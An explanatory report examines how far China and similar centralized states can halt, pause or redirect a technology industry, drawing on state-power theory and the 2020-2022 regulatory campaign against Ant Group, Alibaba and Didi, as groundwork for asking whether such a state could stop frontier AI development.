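# Can centralized states halt, pause or redirect a technology sector?

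## What does it mean for a state to stop or redirect an industry?

Authoritarian governments sometimes order a technology industry to close, pause or change its business. The best-known cases come from China. From October 2020, Chinese regulators moved against financial technology, e-commerce, social media, ride-hailing and food delivery firms, which they had mostly left alone for years. In 2021 the government also acted against private tutoring companies and cryptocurrency miners. Russia and the Gulf monarchies also keep close control of their technology companies, by somewhat different means.

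These episodes bear on whether such a government could, or would, do the same to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A state without competitive elections or independent courts can certainly order an industry to stop, but the order does not guarantee that work will stop in the few thousand offices, flats and warehouses where it takes place.

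### Halt, pause and redirect

A halt is a government order intended to end an activity or industry for good, such as China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects. A pause is a suspension of approvals, services or expansion that the government intends to lift. In July 2021, for instance, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and AI services, stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from registering new users while it investigated the firm's data security. Redirecting an industry means moving its capital, staff or products towards aims the state has chosen. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022), a legal study of the campaign against China's platform companies (firms whose online services connect many users or sellers), found that the campaign gave Beijing leverage to nudge those companies towards cutting-edge technology and away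 from foreign stock markets.

The labels "halt", "pause" and "redirect" describe what the government intended when it gave the order, and the outcome can differ. A pause becomes a halt if nobody lifts it, and a halt can lapse within a year or two. Redirection is probably the hardest for a state to carry out, because an inspector can see whether a firm has closed but will struggle to judge whether its new research department is doing real research.

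### Capacity and will

State capacity is a government's ability to get its decisions carried out. Will is its leaders' desire to make those decisions. When a government doesn't act, it is hard to tell from outside which of the two is missing.

China's platform companies show how hard it is to tell whether a state is unable to control an industry or unwilling to. On Zhang's account, regulators held back because the top leadership was promoting innovation and entrepreneurship, and no agency wanted to threaten the sector's growth. An observer in 2019 could have mistaken this restraint for inability. Enforcement followed within weeks of the leadership changing its mind, but greater capacity may also have contributed. In 2018 the government had merged three antitrust teams into one regulator and placed the CAC directly under the party's Central Committee.

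The party's will to stop or redirect an industry depends partly on its need for legitimacy, which Zhang says rests on economic growth, social stability and nationalism. When a profitable industry angers the public, growth and stability conflict, and the leadership has to choose between them with regime security in mind, meaning its own hold on power rather than the safety of the country or its people. Capacity also affects will, because leaders who expect widespread evasion have a reason not to order the change.

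### Despotic and infrastructural power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power to explain how a state can look all-powerful and still fail to get its way. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, provided the person is at hand. In most historical empires, people out of the ruler's sight were fairly safe.

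Modern democracies are the opposite. Their politicians cannot seize a rival's property or kill him, but their tax offices can deduct tax from wages before workers are paid, and their officials can enforce a rule almost anywhere within the day. Mann combined the two dimensions to define four ideal types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states, which governed through lords, clergy and towns | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
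| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, Persia, Egypt | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, approximately |

A government can be strong in one dimension and weak in the other because the two depend on different things. A ruler can decide alone if no one can refuse, but carrying out the decision requires literate officials, standard measures, fast communications and agencies that divide the work sensibly. Mann pointed out that these techniques grow out of society at large and that none belongs to the state alone. He also suspected a trade-off between the two kinds of power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach for their despotic power, and neither mobilized its population in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

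State control is more complicated where private firms run the infrastructure. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a study of the United States, treats infrastructural power as reciprocal, in that the state works through firms and civil society and they also gain from the relationship. If that holds in China, a government that reaches its citizens through private payment systems and app stores partly depends on the companies it may want to discipline.

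China today has far more despotic and infrastructural power than any emperor had, which puts it in Mann's authoritarian category. But we can infer little from this about its control over any particular industry. For example, a state may know where every large data centre is but not who is teaching algebra in a rented flat.

### How an order travels in China

A major order starts with the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, and in practice with Xi Jinping and the smaller Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into government policy. Ministries and regulators then write the detailed rules: the CAC for online services and data, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) for competition, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) for telecoms and industrial policy. Provincial governments pass the rules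 on to cities and counties, whose staff visit companies' premises. In each province, city and county, a party secretary decides which of the many instructions from above take priority.

Zhang thinks the system is weakest at passing information up to the top leaders. These leaders are generalists who delegate to specialist regulators. The regulators depend on their superiors for their careers and tend to withhold bad news. In Wuhan in early 2020, officials ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings about a new infectious disease for weeks. Once the central leadership made the matter public, drastic quarantines followed across the country. Platform regulation also went from very lax to very harsh.

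According to the standard account, "fragmented authoritarianism", a central policy becomes more malleable as it passes to the agencies and regions that must enforce it, and each of them bends it towards its own goals. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed this framework in 1988, and *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) called it the most durable one for studying Chinese politics.

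Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, attribute this to how the Chinese state is organized. Many decisions need the agreement of several bodies, none of which has authority over the others. Each therefore has something like a veto, so they have to bargain. The reforms of the 1980s also let localities raise money outside the central budget, which made them less responsive to demands from above.

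The model's proponents readily acknowledged its limits. They never claimed that the centre was helpless, and their evidence came overwhelmingly from the economic bureaucracies, whose officials foreign scholars could interview. Nobody had systematic access to ministers or the security services. The model should therefore fit disputes over investment projects better than police operations.

Scholars disagree about whether the fragmented authoritarianism model still fits China under Xi. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, an essay for the Japan Forum on International Relations, notes that Xi's top-down style, known as "top-level design", has led some scholars to stress the model's limitations and others to call for a replacement. There seems to be a strong case for keeping much of the model. Zhang, writing a decade into Xi's rule, still found regulators competing relentlessly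 for turf, and centralization at the top does not by itself change what a county official gains from obeying.

### Which orders local officials obey

O'Brien and Li (1999) argue in *Selective policy implementation in rural China* that local officials decide which policies they can safely ignore largely by whether superiors can measure compliance. Officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, all of which are easy to count, but neglected rules against excessive levies and coercive behaviour. They attribute this pattern to how the party manages its officials. Performance contracts reward results on specified targets, each level of government supervises the officials one level down, and the mass campaigns of the Mao era no longer keep everyone on guard.

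Local non-compliance, meaning the failure of local officials, firms or households to carry out a central order, is not always a defeat for Beijing. O'Brien (2010), in *How Authoritarian Rule Works*, a commentary on the sociologist Xueguang Zhou's research, argues that collusion between local officials and their immediate superiors is part of how the country is governed. The centre issues more ambitious instructions than anyone could fulfil and knows that only some will take effect. O'Brien describes a high-capacity regime that often cannot ensure implementation and sometimes does not try. This makes it hard to separate capacity from will, because a single half-enforced order may reflect a lack of both.

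When the centre wants results, it often turns to campaign-style enforcement, a short burst of intense activity ordered from the top and usually followed by a return to routine. *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2015) models a campaign as a way to mobilize resources and redistribute power. Money and staff arrive, and agencies that normally squabble have to work together. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes how enforcement alternated over three decades between long slack periods, when inspections were few, sanctions were weak and regulated firms had a lot of influence, and short harsh periods, when inspections were frequent, sanctions were severe and firms had little influence. Western police forces and regulators run campaigns too, so the method is not unique to China.

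Firms may simply wait for the inspectors to leave. O'Brien thinks Beijing accepts this, and that periodic pressure limits collusion without ending it. Some newer evidence suggests that campaigns can have a lasting effect if they are repeated. In *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025) studied China's central environmental inspections using confidential government data on individual firms. Before the inspections, economically influential firms broke more pollution standards than others and received fewer penalties. The gap narrowed significantly after the inspections became a recurring institution, and they suggest that the effect extends to the periods between waves. Factories are a fairly easy target, though, because they cannot move quickly and their smoke is visible.

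### The instruments

Chinese authorities have a wide choice of tools. The weaknesses in the right-hand column matter as much as the powers.

| Instrument | What it does | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Make operation illegal without official approval | Operators can work without one |
| Listing approvals | Block a company from raising money on a stock exchange | Existing business continues |
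| Fines | Take money and signal displeasure | A rich firm can pay and carry on |
| Removal from app stores | Cuts off new downloads | Copies already on phones may still work |
| Golden shares | Give a state body special rights, such as a board seat or a veto, through a small stake | Useless against informal operators |
| Party committees | Place a party organization inside the firm | Influence varies with the firm |
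| Detention | Removes a founder or manager | Colleagues may keep the business running |
| Exit bans | Stop a person from leaving the country | No hold on people already abroad |
| Credit | Starves a firm of bank loans | Cash-rich firms need none |
| Electricity | Shuts down machines directly | Officials must first find the site |

Most of these measures work best against a few large, visible companies. Such companies rarely fight back. Zhang notes that few Chinese businesses challenge regulators in court, and that Alibaba thanked the authorities after a fine of almost $2.8 billion. A state can detain a founder using despotic power once it knows where to find them, but cutting the electricity to hundreds of concealed sites takes infrastructural power, including the cooperation of local power companies and of officials who may be earning revenue from those sites. How concentrated and visible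 an industry is therefore affects how far the state can control it, independently of the state's determination.

### Judging whether an order worked

Four measures make the cases comparable.

Speed is the time between the leadership's decision and a visible effect. It can be very short, as when regulators called off the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, forty-eight hours before its debut. The time a problem goes on before any decision should be measured separately, and in the Chinese cases it is often years.

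Completeness is the share of the activity that stopped, counting anything that moved underground or abroad as continuing. For a redirection, it is the share of money and people that moved to the new purpose. Durability is whether the result lasts after inspections end. Campaigns tend to do well on speed and worse on durability, which is a reason to distrust any verdict reached in the first six months.

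The cost of stopping or redirecting an industry includes lost output, jobs, tax revenue and investment, as well as damage to the state's other aims. A government that is able to stop an industry may decide not to because of that cost.

Falling share prices are a popular but poor guide to how completely a state has stopped or redirected an industry. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn and how risky they think those earnings are. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value between late 2020 and mid-2022, while hundreds of millions of people kept using their apps to shop, pay and order meals. The loss is good evidence of financial cost and of investors' fear.

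The disappearance of registered firms is also weak evidence that an industry has stopped. A company that leaves the register may already have been dormant, or it may have changed its official line of business. Its former staff may be doing the same work for cash. Local officials also have more reason to reduce this count than to meet other goals because, as O'Brien and Li explained, a superior can check it from a desk.

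Better evidence comes from measuring the activity itself, through household spending, hours worked, network traffic or electricity use. A fall in these measures may still have another cause, such as a recession or a pandemic. To address this, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group more exposed to the policy with the change over the same period in a less exposed group. The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, and a suitable comparison group can be hard to find after a nationwide ban.

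## How did China subdue its largest internet companies?

Between November 2020 and July 2022, Chinese regulators disciplined three of the country's largest internet companies. Financial regulators stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing, the competition regulator fined Alibaba, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) removed Didi from app stores and later fined it. All three gave in, though how quickly depended a good deal on what the state wanted from them.

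### Ant Group's cancelled listing

Ant grew out of Alipay, a payment service that Alibaba built to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrived. Such services were already popular by the time the central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBOC), recognized them in 2010 and gave them a clear legal basis. Ant later moved into investment funds, insurance and lending. By 2020 it was arranging small loans for hundreds of millions of people and small businesses. Its partner banks put up almost 98% of the money and would bear most of the loss if borrowers defaulted. Nearly 90% of Ant's revenue came from financial services, but the company presented itself as a technology firm. This kept it outside many banking rules and helped it reach a much higher valuation.

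Regulators disagreed about Ant. The securities regulator wanted a well-known company on Shanghai's new technology board and rushed to approve the listing. The PBOC, which would have to help rescue the banks if the loans went bad, had been drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant since 2018. In September 2020, with the listing already under way, it published plans to supervise them as financial holding companies.

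On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, told a financial conference in Shanghai that state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality, and mocked the international accords on bank regulation as a club for the elderly. Zhang reads the speech as a last attempt to lobby against the coming rules, but it had the opposite effect. A newspaper affiliated with the PBOC published rebuttals on three consecutive days. On 31 October a committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that similar financial activities should face the same regulation, whoever carried them out. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives, and released draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan made jointly with a bank. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing the next day, reportedly on Xi Jinping's own instruction.

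The exchange could stop the listing with one announcement, but restructuring Ant required the company's cooperation. On 26 December regulators told Ant to separate payments from lending, hold more capital and reorganize as a financial holding company. Ant was slow to comply, so in April 2021 regulators summoned it again, along with twelve other financial technology firms, and gave more specific orders. A senior banking official did not describe this work as "basically complete" until January 2023. By then Ma had given up control of Ant. Ant also had to sell half of its lending business to state companies, according to a Peterson Institute researcher writing in a forum run by Stanford University's DigiChina project (2023).

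### Alibaba's fine and the Platform Guidelines

Alibaba's offence was its long-standing practice of pressing merchants to sell only on its sites, known in China as "choose one from two". Its competitor JD.com complained to regulators in 2015 and sued in 2017, but the authorities took no substantial action. In November 2020, a week after the Ant suspension, SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines for internet platforms that explicitly addressed the practice.

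The final version, the Platform Guidelines, took effect on 7 February 2021. The guidelines also covered discriminatory pricing and platforms favouring their own products. They extended merger review to companies built on variable interest entities, a contractual structure that lets foreigners invest in Chinese sectors that restrict foreign ownership. Many large internet companies used this structure, and their acquisitions had mostly escaped scrutiny.

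By then, SAMR had begun its case against Alibaba with a dawn raid on 24 December 2020, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. During the investigation, Alibaba argued that SAMR should count only sales by businesses to consumers, not sales between individuals, according to *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, a translation of the official documents by the newsletter Pekingnology. SAMR spent sixteen paragraphs rejecting this. On its broader definition, Alibaba's platforms handled 61.83% of China's online retail sales in 2019, down from 76.21% in 2015, so competitors had been taking market share from Alibaba for years before the state intervened.

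SAMR fined Alibaba on 10 April 2021. Alibaba Group's *Administrative Penalty Decision of Anti-Monopoly Investigation* (2021), a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, gives the fine as 18.228 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. This was 4% of the company's 2019 revenue in China, and the law allowed up to 10%. But it was still three times the previous record, which the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid in 2015, according to Caixin Global (2021). Alibaba had waived its right to a hearing, and it accepted the fine the same day. It had 60 days to appeal, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021).

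Alibaba's quick surrender is less surprising given how small the fine was for a company its size, and a long fight with the regulator could have cost far more. The fine was less than 0.5% of Alibaba's market value, which SAMR's decision put at 4.12 trillion yuan in December 2020. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, a legal commentary, reports that the company's executives expected neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity to have a material effect on its e-commerce business.

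Along with the fine, SAMR sent Alibaba a letter of "administrative guidance" with sixteen demands. Some concerned competition, but others covered privacy, search rankings, staff training and access for rival services. Alibaba had fifteen days to report on how it had corrected the violation and until 30 April to produce a full plan. It also had to submit annual compliance reports for three years. Such guidance isn't legally binding, but Alibaba had just waived its hearing and was unlikely to challenge it. Zhang suspects that SAMR used the antitrust case to extend its influence over other areas of its large portfolio.

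Within days, SAMR and three other bodies summoned 34 internet companies and gave them a month to end similar practices, and all 34 published pledges to comply. SAMR then opened a case against the food delivery company Meituan, and its fines on Meituan and Alibaba together came to $3.3 billion. It was much gentler about past acquisitions. The law capped the penalty for failing to report a merger at 500,000 yuan, a trivial amount for companies of this size, and SAMR did not unwind any of the old deals it reviewed. In July 2021, however, it blocked a new merger between the game-streaming companies Huya and Douyu.

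### Didi's removal from app stores

Unlike the other two, Didi had gone against a recent and fairly specific warning. The CAC had urged the company to postpone its American listing and examine its data security first, because it feared that foreign authorities might gain access to Didi's data. The CAC had not formally banned the listing, and Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021.

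On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi and suspended new registrations. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. People who already had the app could still order rides, but the company could no longer grow, and it lost $38 billion in market value within a month. The CAC also moved to close the loophole Didi had used, with new rules requiring companies that held large amounts of data to pass a security review before listing abroad.

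Didi left the New York exchange on 10 June 2022. On 21 July the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and penalized key executives. The CAC released only a brief decision, citing national security, whereas SAMR had published a reasoned one against Alibaba. The CAC accused Didi of "feigning compliance". It also applied the Personal Information Protection Law to things Didi had done before the law took effect in November 2021, although Chinese law generally forbids retroactive punishment. New users could not sign up again until January 2023, after a pause of eighteen months.

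| Company | Delay before the state acted | First visible effect | Time to comply in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | About two years from the PBOC's first draft rules | Listing suspended 10 days after Ma's speech | More than two years |
| Alibaba | Five years from JD.com's complaint | Fine imposed and accepted 107 days after the raid | Fifteen days for the first report, then annual reports to the end of 2023 |
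| Didi | A few weeks from the CAC's advice | Review opened two days after the listing | About eleven months to delist |

The state took far longer to act against Ant and Alibaba than to get a first result once it did. Companies complied fastest when their boards could do so with a single decision, such as paying a fine or withdrawing a listing. Compliance was slowest at Ant, where regulators wanted to change how the business worked.

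### Why years of laxity ended so suddenly

Zhang explains the change with her HAPPY model, named for its five elements: hierarchy, adaptability, parochialism, pliancy and yelp. Decisions pass through a steep hierarchy. The leaders at the top are adaptable, shifting their priorities as circumstances change, but they have little information about any particular industry. Regulators are parochial, so each looks after its own agency's interests and gives little thought to wider effects. Firms are pliant, in that they obey orders while working hard to influence what those orders will be. The public has few ways to complain and must "yelp", through strikes or public outcry, before anyone in power listens.

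During the lax years, all of these factors favored leniency. In 2015 the State Council launched "Internet Plus", a plan to modernize traditional industries with online technology, and ministries and local governments hurried to show their support. In its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020, the government called for tolerant and cautious regulation of platforms. It was safer for officials to do nothing and keep quiet about problems, because moving against Alibaba in those years would have meant working against national policy, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign had already made them afraid to take the initiative.

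Companies tried to keep regulation light. Investors with family ties to senior leaders could buy into technology firms early, which gave those investors a stake in light regulation. Technology companies also helped draft the E-Commerce Law, which took five years and included more than 100 public conferences. By contrast, the Cybersecurity Law, which the leadership wanted for national security, took only one year to draft and involved little real consultation. Individual consumers had lost too little money to bother with a formal complaint, and censorship suppressed much of their anger.

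A crisis reverses the officials' incentives. Once the leadership has turned against an industry, officials show loyalty by enforcing the rules harshly, which also brings their agencies more power, staff and money. In November 2021, the government raised the rank of SAMR's antitrust bureau, which reportedly planned to expand from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. Courts rarely restrain regulators, and no agency is responsible for the combined effect when they all act at once. In an earlier draft, Zhang compared this to "bang-bang control", the engineering term for a controller that switches abruptly between two states, as a simple thermostat does. In this model, officials seek approval from above throughout, and they switch from lax to harsh because their leaders' priorities change, not because they have become braver or better informed about the public interest.

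The model fits Alibaba very well, since regulators ignored a known complaint for five years and then resolved it in under four months. It fits Ant less well, because the PBOC had pushed for tighter rules since 2018, when the model implies it should have been passive. Zhang argues that the PBOC acted because, as lender of last resort, it would have had to deal with the losses. This is plausible, but if regulators are passive except when their interests lead them to act, the model can accommodate almost any behaviour. Zhang also developed the model after the campaign had begun, so its fit with these cases is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been.

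Some evidence also suggests that the leaders were not so badly informed. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the government began drafting its data security and personal information laws in 2018. In 2019 the State Council published an agenda for the platform economy that outlined many of the later interventions. The collapse of peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched small lenders with borrowers, had also cost investors about 800 billion yuan and made financial regulators nervous about similar businesses. Perhaps the leaders knew roughly what was wrong but cared more about growth.

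If so, the long delay mostly reflects a lack of will, though a lack of capacity probably contributed. Before the 2018 merger of the antitrust agencies, the team responsible for cases like Alibaba's had only about a dozen people, and the division of work between it and another agency was unclear. A determined leadership could have forced through a fine in 2016, but supervising 34 companies at once would have been harder.

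### Rectification or party control?

Zhang's model explains the timing and the violence of the swing better than it explains what the government wanted. Creemers (2023), in *The Great Rectification*, argues that the campaign was meant both to fix existing problems and to fit the sector to new economic priorities. He identifies six goals:

- managing macroeconomic risks
- maintaining control of content
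- addressing emerging social concerns
- remedying market imbalances
- reducing foreign risks
- supporting technological development

The three main cases match three of these goals fairly closely. Ant's lending was a financial risk, Alibaba's exclusive contracts distorted the market, and Didi's listing raised fears about foreign access to data.

Creemers prefers the word "rectification" to "crackdown". In the DigiChina forum he argued that robotics, semiconductors, biotechnology and corporate software were nearly or completely unaffected, and that venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. Official documents also continued to describe the large platforms as vital to China's development. The word "crackdown" suggests temporary severity, whereas he expected the new approach to last. The easing from 2022 makes that prediction harder to judge, but he was surely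 right that Beijing did not want to get rid of these companies.

The campaign may have been less deliberate than a list of six goals implies. In the same forum, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China described it as a set of unrelated regulatory overhauls under the vague slogan of stopping the "disorderly expansion of capital". In the analyst's view, the results were clear where Beijing knew what it objected to, as with thinly capitalized online lenders, and confused where it did not. An Asia Society researcher thought tighter censorship should not count as part of the campaign because it only happened at the same time. Creemers himself accepts that regulators would have tightened censorship anyway.

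Others think the party mainly wanted control. In their view, private companies that employed millions and held a great deal of data about the population had become a rival source of power, and Xi wanted to tame them before the October 2022 party congress. Decent evidence supports this view. The authorities had tolerated Ant's business for years but stopped its listing ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, insulted them in public. The CAC wrote about Didi like a superior rebuking a disobedient subordinate. Ma lost control of Ant, and state bodies took golden shares in several other platform companies.

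Creemers replies that a vendetta against Ma would not explain why Tencent and Didi suffered too, and that anyone who says the party wanted control should explain what it wanted the control for. The first point is strong against explanations based on a feud between Xi and Ma, but weak against the broader claim that the party wanted control, since a party worried about private power would naturally go after several companies. The second point is stronger, because minimum loan contributions and rules about exclusive contracts are a roundabout way to pursue power for its own sake. Most likely, the policy aims were real and older than the quarrel with Ma, and open defiance determined who was punished first and how harshly.

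Under any of these explanations, Beijing wanted the companies to survive. Alibaba kept selling goods and Didi kept carrying passengers throughout. The campaign is therefore good evidence that the Chinese state can discipline a few dozen large, visible companies, but much weaker evidence that it could close an industry whose owners and customers wanted to keep it going.

### The effect on investment and new companies

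The most widely quoted cost of the campaign is the loss of more than $1 trillion in Chinese technology companies' market value. The figure seems to come from the financial press's tallies of share prices, and later writers often repeat it without listing the companies or giving an exact starting date. It measures the fall from near the companies' peak to a later low. The state did not collect this money, and its fines on Alibaba, Meituan and Didi totaled about $4.5 billion.

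A few companies also dominate any such total. Alibaba was worth about $630 billion in December 2020, so if its share price halved, that would account for nearly a third of the trillion. The total also includes losses from other things that worried investors in those years, such as American threats to delist Chinese companies, rising interest rates and pandemic lockdowns.

Hiring data come closer to measuring real activity. A Rhodium Group analyst reported in the DigiChina forum that recruitment growth at China's leading internet companies, from ride-hailing to gaming, was down 50% year on year in December 2021, while technology firms elsewhere were recruiting heavily. The figures, from the Chinese professional networking site Maimai, cover only the leading firms.

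The most careful estimate concerns start-ups. Rong, Sokol and colleagues published it in *Management Science* in 2025 as *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, and summarize it in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. Regulators often hope that restraining dominant companies will make room for new ones, and Rong and colleagues examined whether the Platform Guidelines had done so. They collected data on investments and new firms in 168 technology-related industries from 2020 to 2022. Large platforms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan had a significant presence in 41 of these industries before the guidelines, and the other 127 served as the comparison group.

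Rong and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed after February 2021. The number of monthly investments fell by 22.66% in the exposed industries relative to the others, and the entry of new firms fell by 17.37%. These are relative changes, so the exposed industries did not necessarily shrink by that much. Hypothetically, if investments had risen by 10% in the comparison group and fallen by 15% in the exposed group, the exposed group would have ended up about 23% below where it would have been had it kept pace.

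Most of the decline was in seed and other early-stage funding, which investors provide before anyone knows whether a business will work. Investors did not seem to be moving the money abroad. Rong and colleagues think they held back because they were unsure which business models regulators would tolerate. The founders who did start companies in these industries also moved away from business models that resembled those of the big platforms, although regulators had not ordered them to.

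The comparison cannot remove the effects of the many other policies that fell mainly on platform-related industries. The Alibaba fine came two months after the guidelines. The Didi review followed in July 2021, as did new restrictions on foreign listings, which made it harder for venture investors to cash out. New data laws took effect later that year. It is therefore safer to attribute the results for start-ups near the platforms to the whole campaign than to the antitrust guidelines alone.

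The choice of dates could also bias the estimate in either direction. SAMR published the draft guidelines in November 2020, the same month the Ant listing collapsed. If investors were already pulling back by February 2021, the study understates the damage. But its starting year was the first year of the pandemic, when demand for online services was unusually high. Part of the later fall may have been a return to normal, which would break the assumption that the two groups were otherwise on parallel paths and lead the study to overstate the damage.

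Government policy may also have affected the comparison group. Beijing was encouraging investment in chips, robotics and other technologies it considered strategic. If some of those industries were among the 127 and drew money away from e-commerce or delivery start-ups, the gap between the groups would widen even if total investment stayed the same. Some of the 22.66% would then be capital that the state had redirected rather than scared away. The record venture investment of 2021 is consistent with this, but doesn't prove it.

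## Why did Beijing ease its campaign against the platforms?

Beijing began to ease the campaign in March 2022, sixteen months after regulators stopped Ant's listing and while Didi was still under investigation. Observers usually give one of three reasons: a weak economy forced the leadership to retreat, the campaign had met its goals, or rivalry with the United States made the companies useful again. Each has some support, but the order of events counts against its simplest version.

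### The signals of spring 2022

On 16 March 2022 Vice Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's financial stability committee, which had agreed to tighten the rules on online finance just before the Ant suspension. The committee told regulators to complete the rectification of large platform companies "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022). It also told government agencies to consult financial regulators before adopting any policy that could significantly affect the capital market.

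Share prices had been plunging. Fortune (2022) reported that investors feared American sanctions over Beijing's pact with Moscow, as well as a wave of lockdowns in China's major cities.

On 29 April the Politburo said it wanted regulators to finish the rectification, move to "regularized supervision" and introduce specific measures to support the platforms, according to the official summary translated in CSIS's *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022). Shares in Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan rose more than 15%, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022). That month the games regulator also resumed approving new titles after a nine-month freeze. On 17 May Liu He endorsed stock-market listings by digital companies at home and abroad, according to DigiChina's translation, *Liu He* (2022).

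Analysts disagreed about how far the easing would go. Asia Society's *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground* treated the March statement as a sign that Beijing's anti-monopoly policies would soon end. The newsletter Sinocism predicted that the regulations would stay and that officials would carry them out better. Sinocism's forecast proved more accurate. On 7 May the authorities banned minors from sending virtual gifts on livestreaming platforms. MERICS's *Digital industry + Hong Kong's new Chief Executive + Economic downward spiral*, a briefing from a German research institute, concluded that there would be no return to laissez-faire.

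### From Didi's return to the private economy law

The changes came slowly. The CAC fined Didi in July 2022, four months after Liu He's meeting, and let it register new users again only in January 2023. In July 2023 financial regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, and many investors took this as the end of the case.

The clearest political gesture came on 17 February 2025, when Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. Jack Ma sat in the front row, along with the heads of Huawei, BYD and Tencent. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also attended. His AI company had surprised the industry a month earlier with a model close to the best American ones. By holding the meeting, Xi signaled to officials that it was safe to support private companies again, but it did not bind the leadership to anything. He had held a similar meeting in November 2018, two years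 before the campaign began.

On 30 April 2025 the national legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, China's first law devoted to private business, and it took effect on 20 May. It promises private companies equal access to markets, forbids arbitrary fines and fees, and limits when officials can pursue companies in other regions for money. It also affirms the party's leadership over the private economy. These protections mainly address abuses by local officials, so they would probably have done little for Ant or Didi, which central regulators disciplined. A company invoking the law against those regulators would still need a court willing to rule against them.

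### The game-spending rules of December 2023

Beijing retreated fastest on draft rules to limit the time and money people spent on online games, which never took effect. The National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA), which regulates video games, published the draft on 22 December 2023. According to *万流归海 新章重塑*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (许, 何 and colleagues, 2023), the 64-article draft addressed a gap in regulation. The NPPA had taken over responsibility for online games in 2018, the rules of the ministry previously in charge had lapsed in 2019, and nobody had issued a comprehensive replacement.

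Two articles caused most of the alarm. Article 17 would have banned games from forcing players into combat, which is how most multiplayer games work. Article 18 would have required spending limits and barred features that encourage spending, such as daily login rewards. Tencent's shares fell 12%, and shares of its competitor NetEase fell almost 25%. The industry lost about $80 billion in market value in a day.

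The next day, the NPPA softened its tone and promised to improve the rules after "earnestly studying" public views, according to Reuters' *China regulator to 'earnestly study' public concerns over draft video gaming rules* (2023). On Monday, Christmas Day, it approved 105 domestic games, the first time it had approved more than 100 at once, according to China Daily's *Measures when games go beyond entertainment* (2023). When the Hong Kong market reopened on Wednesday, Tencent rose by as much as 6% and NetEase by more than 10%, according to Lionel Lim's *Shares of Tencent and NetEase bounce back* (Fortune, 2023). Both stocks remained well below their earlier prices.

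Feng Shixin soon lost his post as head of the publishing unit of the party's publicity department, which oversees the NPPA. Reuters, citing five anonymous sources, reported that his superiors had removed him within days of the draft's release. According to Lim (2024), in *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games*, the South China Morning Post suggested that he had stepped down.

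The NPPA softened its position one day after publishing the draft, but left the text online until the public consultation closed on 22 January 2024. By the next morning, 32 days after publication, the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website (Ye, 2024, *China regulator removes draft video game rules from website; shares jump*, Reuters). The regulator gave no explanation. Analysts thought the removal unusual, because drafts normally stay online after a consultation, and some expected a revised version.

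Because companies never had to comply with these rules, the episode is evidence about the state's will to enforce them but not about its capacity. It also suggests that coordination was still poor. In March 2022 Liu He's committee told agencies to clear market-moving policies with financial regulators in advance, yet 21 months later a publishing regulator caused a market rout that apparently surprised the government too. This fits Zhang's account of regulators who focus on their own remit and ignore wider effects. But the leadership had become less tolerant of market losses by the end of 2023, when it was unwilling to accept them for even a weekend, than in the 2021 campaign, when it accepted much larger ones for over a year.

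### Did a weak economy force the retreat?

The economy gave the leadership reason to worry. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

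Neither number can explain a decision made in March 2022, when youth unemployment was about 16% and the worst of that year's lockdowns had not yet happened. But the stock market was already falling, forecasts were worsening, and economists thought the leadership's 5.5% growth target would be difficult to reach. Fear of a slump therefore explains the timing better than the slump itself. The high unemployment of 2023 may help to explain why the easing continued.

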